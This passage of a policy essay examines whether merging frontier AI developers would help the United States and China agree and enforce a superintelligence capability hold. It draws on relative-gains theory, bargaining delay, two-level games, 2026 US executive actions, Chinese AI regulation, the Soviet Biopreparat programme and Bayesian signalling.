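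If AI developers behaved like the participants in these experiments, a partial merger would achieve little. Combining the three leading American companies while China kept dozens of developers would leave far more than four parties, and in the experiments cooperation appeared mainly when there were only two. But many of the clearest results come from markets where participants could not communicate. Governments negotiating a hold could talk, sign documents and send inspectors, which might help a larger group cooperate. The participants also had only some earnings at stake, and nobody could win the market permanently by cheating once. The experiments are good evidence that the number of parties affects cooperation when they cannot talk, but much weaker evidence about a treaty on superintelligence.

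### Two may be the worst number when rivals compare their gains

A government may reject a deal that benefits its own country because the deal benefits a rival more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, and it weakens the case for having only two parties. Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more.

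Suppose a deal gives the United States 3 units of benefit and China 4, and that the United States subtracts 0.9 times the average gain of all other states from its own. If China is the only other state, the deal is worth 3 − 0.9 × 4, or −0.6, to the United States, which refuses it. If there are four other states and China is the only one of them to gain, their average gain is 1. The same deal is then worth 3 − 0.9 × 1, or 2.1, and the United States accepts. If two states each cared only about the difference between their gains, no deal could make both better off, because any relative gain for one would be a relative loss for the other.

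Snidal's result is about states, though, and merging developers doesn't change how many states there are. Washington and Beijing would compare their gains in any deal between the two governments, including one that left their companies separate. His result is therefore more an objection to relying on a two-party deal than to merging developers to reach one. Merging does make the problem worse if it replaces a wider bargain in which the companies have a say. A national project has one main rival to compare itself with, while a company negotiating with nine others has several and may care mostly about its own profits.

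Adding countries to a deal would not necessarily help as much as the example suggests, either. A government that fears China in particular will not feel much safer because Canada and Brazil gained nothing. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states matter most, which fairly describes frontier AI. He also found that relative gains matter much less if the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both governments believed that racing would probably end in disaster even for the winner, each would prefer to stop as long as the other did, and concern for relative gains would be less of an obstacle.

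Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, did not accept that larger numbers solve the problem. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) presents the dispute as an exchange. Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof, without those assumptions, that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases.

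Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed the result on different grounds. He argued that states compare percentage gains, not absolute amounts, and that the number of states usually grows because an existing state breaks up. On those assumptions, concerns about relative gains can still prevent cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

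In the earlier example, suppose the United States and China each start with 100 units of power, so that the deal increases American power by 3% and Chinese power by 4%. If China broke up into four equal states that each gained 1 unit, the average gain outside the United States would fall from 4 units to 1, and the deal's value to the United States would rise from −0.6 to 2.1. But each new state would have started with only 25 units, so each would still gain 4%, and the deal would still be worth −0.6 if gains were measured in percentages. A merger reverses the break-up, so it makes cooperation harder if the parties compare absolute gains but may make no difference if they compare percentages.

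Changing the terms can also remove the obstacle. If China transferred half a unit to the United States, each would gain 3.5, and the deal would be worth 0.35 to each even with only two states. Fearon argues that relative gains block a deal only if two conditions hold. The states must be unable to divide the benefits in a way that preserves their present balance of power, and unable to promise not to exploit any advantage later. The second condition probably holds for AI, since a country with a decisive lead could break almost any promise. The first is less certain, because negotiators could adjust the number of chips each side may run or give the weaker side more access to the AI that the hold allows.

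*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) takes the more radical view that gains are always relative when states bargain over something worth fighting for. If two states divide a dollar, a bigger share for one means a smaller share for the other. This describes a dispute over chips or the size of the American lead quite well, but it poorly describes the main purpose of a hold, which is to lower the chance of losing control of AI. Both countries benefit from that, and neither has to take the benefit from the other.

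### The terms of a hold could take too long to settle

Having few parties mostly helps them keep an agreement, but first they have to choose one from many possible agreements. Fearon shows that the conditions that make an agreement durable can also make it slow to reach. If a state expects the terms to last for decades, small improvements are worth a lot, so it has more reason to hold out for a better offer.

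Fearon models this with two states that both prefer either of two deals to no deal but disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and waiting is costly. Let x be the value to one state of its preferred deal and y the value to it of the other deal, both between 0 and 1. The other state values the same deals at 1 − x and 1 − y. If going without an agreement costs the states c₁ and c₂ in each period, and both discount the future at a rate r, the average delay, when they don't settle at once, is

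(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon gives an example in which x is 1, y is 0 and each state's cost is 5. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and they agree within a year about 63% of the time. At 5% the average delay is two years, and at 1% it is ten. These figures come from the slowest equilibrium in the model, and the states could agree sooner in other equilibria. But even a two-year delay could be too long if superintelligence is close.

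Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. The arms race had only two sides, the United States and the Soviet Union, and they could expect to face each other for a long time, yet they kept up the expensive race. Poor monitoring was part of the reason, but Fearon thinks agreeing on terms was a greater obstacle, because American leaders believed they could bear the cost for longer. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power. An American government with seven times China's compute might reason the same way.

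Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he points out. In his model the states can choose between only two deals, whereas real negotiators can agree on something in between. When both sides know each other's costs and can make any offer, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. When they don't know each other's costs, the models give different results on whether more patience means more delay, since a state may hold out to prove that it can. Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time. This could make a hold easier to agree on if both governments expect it to end when the safety research is finished, unless they also expect whoever is ahead at that point to stay ahead.

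Larger groups have one bargaining advantage over two parties, because a state that holds out risks being left out of a deal among the others. When talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act, a treaty to deepen the European common market, France and Germany threatened this by raising the prospect of their own free trade area. Fearon notes that such a threat works only on states the agreement doesn't need. A hold needs every developer capable of reaching superintelligence alone, so in a negotiation among ten such companies, each could demand special terms with little fear that the other nine would go ahead without it. A merger would take that power away from the individual companies, although the two governments would still have it over each other.

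## Whether two governments can speak for every developer that matters

Having fewer parties makes a hold easier only if each party can keep its promises. Premise 2 is that Washington and Beijing can ensure that every important developer, at home and abroad, complies for as long as the hold lasts. During 2026 the American government took two finished AI models off the market within hours, and the Chinese government has for years decided which AI products its public may use. Enforcing a hold requires more control than this, because a hold limits what developers train, including models they never release.

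### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game on two boards. A leader faces foreign counterparts at one board and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the other. Any agreement has to satisfy the domestic players too, and Putnam calls their consent ratification, whether or not anyone votes. For example, the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930, and trade unions can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it.

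A country's win-set is the range of agreements that its domestic groups would accept, and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the only open question in a hold is what share of the two countries' combined compute China may run. Chinese leaders could win domestic approval for any share of at least 20%, and the American president could win it for any Chinese share up to 40%. Any share from 20% to 40% would then be acceptable in both countries. If a powerful American group lowered the president's limit to 25%, a deal would still be possible, and on better terms for the United States, because the president could credibly refuse to go higher. If the group lowered the limit to 15%, no share would be acceptable in both countries.

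Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government chooses to break an agreement it could keep, from involuntary defection, where it wants to keep the agreement but can't because people at home won't go along. During trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports for customs duties, but Congress then failed to ratify the change.

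Merging mainly helps prevent involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep the deal but can't make its developers comply. If private companies own the chips, a president who has promised a hold depends on the companies to obey and the courts to allow it. If the state runs the only project, the president can order it to stop. But merging does nothing to prevent a government from defecting voluntarily, and it may make cheating easier.

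Merging would probably also leave domestic rivals in place. Putnam objects to treating a state as having a single mind, and cites a study of international crises that found the top decision-makers divided half the time. A national project would put the heads of competing laboratories into one organisation with military and intelligence officials who had less say over the separate companies. Its members could still compete for chips, promotion and the president's attention, though no longer for customers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, the oversight committee splits 6 to 4 over slowing down. A formal treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, however many developers the country had.

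Separate companies might even help a leader who wants a deal. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany promised more government spending, Japan promised faster growth and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it win. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the spending and let other countries push him into it.

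A hold would need similar allies. In June 2026, Anthropic joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Safeguards are much less than a hold, but the request suggests that some American companies might support a president who sought one. Their executives would probably be less free to campaign in public if they were inside a national project.

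Putnam calls the two-board game a metaphor, and not everyone accepts the theory he built on it. Milne (2011) challenged the theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archives on the Vietnam peace talks. The distinction between governments that won't comply and governments that can't is useful here even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

### What Washington could already order in 2026

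On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the definition of a covered model was too narrow.

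Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power, an export-control directive to Anthropic. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It believed the government was worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but considered the weakness too minor to justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

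The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

OpenAI accepted limits without a formal order. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies with access. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

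Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later agreed from the other side of politics. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Just Security may well be right about the law, but the law did not decide these two cases, because Anthropic complied on the day it received the directive and OpenAI agreed to a request.

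These episodes are fairly good evidence that Washington can stop a company from selling a model, but weaker evidence that it can enforce a hold. A developer could break a hold by keeping its best model in-house and using it to build the next. The directive to Anthropic came closest to affecting research inside a laboratory, because it covered foreign employees. A similar order might take many researchers off a project, but their American colleagues could presumably continue the work. The June order's test is also too narrow, because it measures hacking ability, while a hold would have to limit AI's ability to improve itself or escape control.

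Chinese negotiators would also have trouble judging how reliable an American promise was. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its review framework by 13 October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A hold might have to last through several elections, and a future president could undo the promise. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

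The Defense Production Act might give the government more control over training. In *AI 2027*, the government uses it to move computing power between companies. Rozenshtein (2026) examined the law in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use it against the company. The government has a well-established power to put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. It can also make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain a model would be harder to defend than an order to supply an existing model on new terms, because the law may not let the government demand a product that a company does not make.

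By the same reasoning, the government might find it easier to transfer data-centre capacity than to dictate how a company trains its AI. But Rozenshtein also notes that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous laws. At the time, Congress had extended the act only to September 2026. A threat to use the law might still be enough to make companies cooperate, but a foreign government relying on a hold for its own safety would want something firmer.

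### Shares in the companies, or the companies themselves

On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar to the administration in early 2025. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) described a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, so that taxpayers would pay nothing. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by then, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

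Senator Bernie Sanders proposed much more in a bill announced on 2 June, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have seats on the companies' boards. The administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Supporters of a government stake argue that the public should share in the profits because public research helped create the technology, and that a stake would give the government some influence over how companies use their most powerful systems. Critics reply that the government would be regulating companies it hoped to profit from, and would favour them over smaller competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up the merger of corporate and government power.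 R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objected to minority stakes as well as outright ownership, because in both cases officials would start to decide which companies and technologies succeed.

For a capability hold, the rights attached to the shares matter more than the number of shares. A 5% stake with no special rights would give the government almost no control over training. If the government had half the votes in every leading company, it could probably make them all stop training, even if they never merged. But it would lose money whenever they stopped, which might make it less willing to support a long pause.

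*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes full public ownership of both companies if investors abandon them. The government would turn their research into something like the national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. The new laboratories would aim to make AI useful and give up the goal of building artificial general intelligence. The public could also decide how much computing power to use for training.

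Some of the plan would suit a hold very well, but it covers only two developers, and Google would still be free to race. Schneier and Sanders also hope that public ownership would make the most important models open. If that meant publishing their weights, anyone with enough chips could take a model at the agreed limit and try to improve it.

Forcing companies into public ownership might also drive away the people who make them valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory to imagine how this could happen. The government first demands an existing model without the company's restrictions, then the newest model, and finally a version retrained to stop refusing military requests. Staff work more slowly, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors get scared, and the government has to rescue the company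 with loans in return for board seats and more classified work. By the time the government has control, the best AI is being built elsewhere.

The scenario is invented, and it describes pressure on one company but not on its rivals. Merging every American developer would leave researchers with fewer other places to work in the country. Losing speed would also matter much less than in a race, because a hold is meant to slow development. But jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to be among the first to leave, because they have strong convictions and many can afford to give up their shares. They are the people a hold would need most, and a few of them might move to countries outside the agreement.

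### Dozens of Chinese developers under one government

The number of serious developers in China depends on the definition of "serious". By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services, but many of their providers had no prospect of training a frontier model. Gul's more useful count is dozens of companies with competitive models. The number that could exceed an agreed limit within a year or two is probably smaller, because these companies share only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

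The Chinese state has strong powers over all of China's AI developers. The James Madison Institute notes that the state can veto the AI products its citizens use and control their output. It can punish even the largest technology companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and in April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

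China has also shown that a small shareholding can carry considerable influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The stake was much smaller than the 5% Altman suggested for the American government, but it came with a formal role in running the business.

China's rules for generative AI have the same weakness as American controls on release. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Beijing could surely order a company to stop a particular training run, but it would first need to know about the run, and a registration system for public products does not provide that information.

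The Chinese state doesn't always act as one either, because local governments have their own interests. In 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. A city that has invested in a developer and hopes for jobs and tax revenue from it may be reluctant to report it for training too large a model. Putnam's advice to think of the state as "they" seems to apply to China too, though a determined leadership in Beijing could probably overrule a city more easily than a US president could overrule Congress.

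By late November there was little sign of the Chinese merger that *AI 2027* imagines for mid-2026, and Gul still described many separate companies. This fits an earlier policy that also left companies independent. In 2017 the science ministry chose a "national team" for AI and assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

China does merge companies. In 2015 it combined its two main train manufacturers into CRRC, but the state already owned both. Merging its leading AI developers would be a bigger step, because many have private owners and some have foreign shareholders. It would also give up the insurance that Gul sees in having many developers, so an American demand that China merge first could look to Chinese leaders like a demand to become more fragile.

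### A single state project that cheated

Merging gives a government more control over its developers, but the other side also needs to know what the government is doing with that control. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for the argument for merging, because it was a centralised state project that broke a treaty for about twenty years.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it when it opened for signature in 1972, and became one of the three governments that keep the treaty documents. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that produced medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat secretly worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. At its height it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and the military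 ran other laboratories.

The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and other countries learned of the programme mainly through accidents and defectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments knew little about the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

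By then Biopreparat had been hiding its work for about 15 years. Under the formula given earlier, two equal parties that took this long to discover a breach would each need a discount factor of about 0.95 a year to keep an agreement. That is higher than the factor each of eight equal parties would need if they discovered breaches within a year.

Biopreparat also shows how a programme can hide among permitted activities. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, just as the same chips can run safety experiments or train a forbidden model. A national project would have a good reason to own huge data centres during a hold, because its researchers would need them. A large data centre uses far more electricity than a fermenter and is much harder to conceal. Inspectors could count the buildings from space, but they would still have to find out what the chips inside were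 doing.

The American biological weapons programme was also centralised. The US Army ran it, and President Nixon ended it with an announcement in November 1969. Because the government owned the laboratories and the weapons, he didn't have to persuade any companies. Centralisation didn't make the Soviet government cheat, but state control made it easier for Soviet leaders to carry on in secret, just as it made it easier for Nixon to stop. The effect of merging therefore depends heavily on what each government wants and on how well the other can check.

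A government's aims can also depend on what it thinks its rival is doing. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States had secretly kept its own programme. A national project closed to outsiders could produce the same suspicion about AI. Researchers in separate companies change employers, publish papers and gossip about their rivals, which gives foreign governments some idea of what the companies are doing. A merged project with security clearances and one employer might leak much less.

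Even a leader who wants to comply may not control the whole state. In 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's offensive biological weapons programme and agreed to let British and American experts visit Russian sites, but they never got into the military's main biological laboratories. Outsiders still can't be sure whether Russia's government was unable to keep its promise, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, or chose not to, which he calls voluntary defection.

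### Developers that neither government controls

Some of the developers and suppliers that matter may be in neither country. By the estimates given earlier, around 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. This is almost twice China's share, but it is spread over many countries, and American companies own some of it.

Even a small risk from each developer outside the US and China adds up over several years. Suppose Washington and Beijing both keep a hold perfectly, but five developers elsewhere each have a 2% chance per year of passing the limit. The chance that none of them does so in three years is 0.98 to the power of 15, or about 74%, so the hold would fail about one time in four. These figures are invented, and the risk may be lower for now because no third country has a developer at the frontier.

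Washington's pressure on American companies could create more of these outsiders. When the United States cut off Anthropic's models in June, Sobhan reported, some European lawmakers described American power as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, according to Schneier and Sanders, and several other countries have public supercomputers that run AI models. A national project would increase Washington's control over the best Western AI, so allies might want alternatives even more. A two-party deal that froze AI at an agreed level would also give them a fixed level to catch up to.

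Openly released models raise a different problem because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This may not matter much if the model is well below the agreed limit. But if either side published a model at the limit, any country or company with enough chips could build on it. The US government might not be able to prevent such a release by regulation. According to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Supreme Court rulings have left it only a narrow path to restricting open models.

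Merging would help with future models, because a national project could keep their weights secret, but not with open models that people already have. Chinese developers have been among the most active publishers of open models, so Beijing would have to end a practice that has won its companies users around the world.

Some nuclear arms control agreements have left out important countries. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China tested its first bomb there 14 months after the treaty was signed and continued atmospheric tests until 1980.

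Neither superpower could speak for its ally when the test ban was negotiated in 1963. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the two governments had since fallen out. President Kennedy tried to bring President de Gaulle into the ban and failed. France and China both saw their own bombs partly as protection against depending on a superpower, so a treaty between the superpowers gave them little reason to stop. A country that wants its own AI because it distrusts both Washington and Beijing might likewise see little reason to join a hold agreed between them.

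The treaty survived because the outsiders could not defeat its purpose. The three signatories stopped testing above ground, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and they could keep improving their weapons with underground tests. French and Chinese bombs did not come close to overturning the balance between the superpowers. A capability hold is different because a single outsider could defeat it.

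The end of New START shows that an agreement between two countries can also become harder to renew as a third grows stronger. The treaty took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. In 2020 the first Trump administration pushed for China to join talks on a successor. China refused, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but the United States later renewed its demand to include China, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

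China was only one of the obstacles. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and inspections had stopped before that. Still, a third AI developer might copy China's position. In early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. Equal limits would barely have constrained a country so far below them, while a freeze at existing levels would have kept it permanently behind. If a hold lasted long enough for another country to approach the frontier, Washington and Beijing might each refuse to renew it without that country, which might refuse to join for the same reasons as China.

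However, no country can yet make the most advanced AI chips entirely alone, whereas France and China could build nuclear weapons with their own scientists and factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. If these countries refused to sell to anyone outside the hold and helped to track existing chips, most outsiders would struggle to reach the frontier.

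This makes the chipmaking countries part of the bargain even if only two governments sign it. They would lose sales during a hold, and Taiwan might fear that other countries would have less reason to protect it. The United States would need these countries' consent, which it could probably win, since it has persuaded several of them to restrict exports to China. China would also have to believe that American allies were not helping with a secret American project.

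Control over chips would probably weaken with time as well, because developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If the compute needed to reach the agreed limit halved every year, an outsider would need only an eighth as much after three years and about 3% after five. A national project could stop its own researchers from publishing methods that speed this up, but it couldn't stop researchers in other countries from discovering them. Two governments might therefore speak for nearly every developer that matters in the first year of a hold, but for noticeably fewer by the fifth.

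## Whether merging developers tells a rival that a race has begun

A merger would probably come before any deal, so the other government would have to guess its purpose for months or years. Premise 3 is that the rival would not take the merger as the start of a race. This premise looks doubtful if one country merges its developers alone and in secret. It is more plausible if the merging government also takes steps that a government trying to win would refuse to take, but such steps require large sacrifices.

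### Why a precaution can look like a threat

In 1903 a British army officer wrote a memorandum about extending a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He thought that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only it built one. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. The political scientist Robert Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the officer never mentioned that neither side might build.

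This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Its neighbours therefore had reason to worry whether or not Britain wanted a war.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. He calls the situation "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and the preparations look alike, because peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have good reason to use them first. If defenders have the advantage but the preparations still look alike, peaceful states may alarm one another, but they can wait and see. Jervis thinks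 most of history has been like this. If the preparations look different, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone, though it may still face an aggressor.

With AI, the advantage of attacking corresponds roughly to the advantage of being first. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for the leader to remake the world order. If they are right, China could respond slowly to an American merger. But people who want a capability hold usually believe that the first country to build superintelligence might gain permanent control. The argument for merging therefore has to work even if waiting to see what a rival intends could be fatal.

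### A merger to stop and a merger to win

Outsiders can sometimes work out a state's intentions from what it builds. Forts and fixed guns, for example, suggest defensive aims because they can't be used to invade another country. Governments also watch for acts that a peaceful country would have no reason to take. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any more, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

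It is hard to think of a merger that would be as plainly defensive as a fort. A government that wanted a hold and a government that wanted to win would both gather their chips and researchers, guard the model weights, and keep running very capable AI for safety research. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans a merger to protect the American lead. That merger goes ahead almost unchanged in the ending where the United States slows down, so Chinese intelligence officers would have had little reason to think its purpose had changed.

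Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about telling a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they accept Vaynman and Volpe's view that AI in general falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look so alike that inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. But they argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy.

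Even if the exception is sound, it doesn't solve the problem with a merger. A project built for a hold would also have enormous data centres and AI close to human level, so it would look like a paused superintelligence project. Outsiders would have to find out whether it was about to train the next model. Measuring its progress wouldn't settle the matter because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and disagree about how far it had shifted the balance of power.

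A government that merged its AI developers might not notice that it was frightening anyone. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, and quoted the Bible on the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses this exchange to show how leaders who are sure of their own good intentions treat a rival's objections as proof that the rival is hostile. An American president who had merged the laboratories to stop racing might likewise conclude from Chinese protests that China had been planning to race.

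Keeping the companies separate also gives a rival some warning. If Washington decided to race with all of its national resources, it would first have to merge the companies, and China would probably notice. After a merger, a president could turn a holding project into a racing one with a single order. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so China would have to consider what the next president might do with the project as well as what the current one wanted.

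### What a suspicious government should conclude

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much a merger might matter. Suppose Chinese leaders think the American government is equally likely to seek dominance or a hold. Suppose they also believe it would merge its developers with a probability of 0.8 if it sought dominance and 0.4 if it sought a hold. These numbers are illustrative.

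In a hypothetical group of 100 American governments, 50 seek dominance and 50 seek a hold. Of those seeking dominance, 40 merge their developers, compared with 20 of those seeking a hold. If Chinese leaders see a merger, there is therefore a 40 in 60 chance, or 67%, that the government seeks dominance.

Suppose the United States also offers to let Chinese inspectors into the project. A government seeking dominance would do this with a probability of 0.1, and one seeking a hold with 0.6. Of the 40 merging governments that seek dominance, 4 would make the offer, as would 12 of the 20 that seek a hold. The probability that the United States seeks dominance therefore falls to 4 in 16, or 25%.

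The same assumptions give a figure for every combination, if a government is equally likely to offer inspections whether or not it has merged its developers:

| What China sees | Governments seeking dominance | Governments seeking a hold | Chance that the US seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, inspections offered | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Merger, no inspections | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| No merger, inspections offered | 1 | 18 | 5% |
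| No merger, no inspections | 9 | 12 | 43% |

In this example, offering inspections reassures China more than merging alarms it, but offering inspections without merging reassures it most. The figures may understate the case for merging, because a government might find it harder to promise access to buildings that private companies own. A merger could therefore make a credible offer of inspections more likely.

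A step reassures a rival only to the extent that a government seeking dominance is less likely to take it than one seeking a hold. A government seeking dominance is twice as likely to merge its developers, so the merger doubles the odds that the United States seeks dominance and raises suspicion from 50% to 67%. A step that a government seeking a hold is twice as likely to take would bring suspicion back to 50%. A speech about peaceful intentions would do almost nothing, since both kinds of government would give one. If the probability of giving it were 0.9 for a government seeking dominance and 0.95 for one seeking a hold, suspicion would fall only from 67% to about 65%.

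How China should respond also depends on what it stands to lose. Katzke and Futerman describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In their example, both get 10 if they stop and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the United States will stop, China does at least as well by stopping when

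10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be at least one-ninth, or about 11%. If a government seeking a hold would stop and one seeking dominance would not, China should still stop after seeing a merger, because there is a 33% chance that the United States will stop too.

But Katzke and Futerman also say that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, so the payoff of 0 for stopping alone, only slightly below the 1 each country gets from a race, may be too high. If stopping alone were worth −5 to China, *p* would have to be at least 43% for China to stop. China would then stop at even odds, but it would race after seeing an unexplained merger and stop if the United States also offered inspections. At −20 the threshold would be about 72%, and of these three situations only the merger with inspections, at 75%, would persuade China to stop.

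China's reaction also depends on what its leaders already believe. If they were already 90% sure that the United States sought dominance, a merger would raise this only to 95%, and an offer of inspections would lower it only to 75%. The merger would do little harm because they would already have little trust in the United States, but rebuilding that trust would take much more than one offer.

### How Chinese analysts have read American plans

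In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The wording left little room for a peaceful interpretation. When the commissioners later discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), they still aimed to reach AGI first. Tong reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public–private partnerships but gave no specific plan for investment. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

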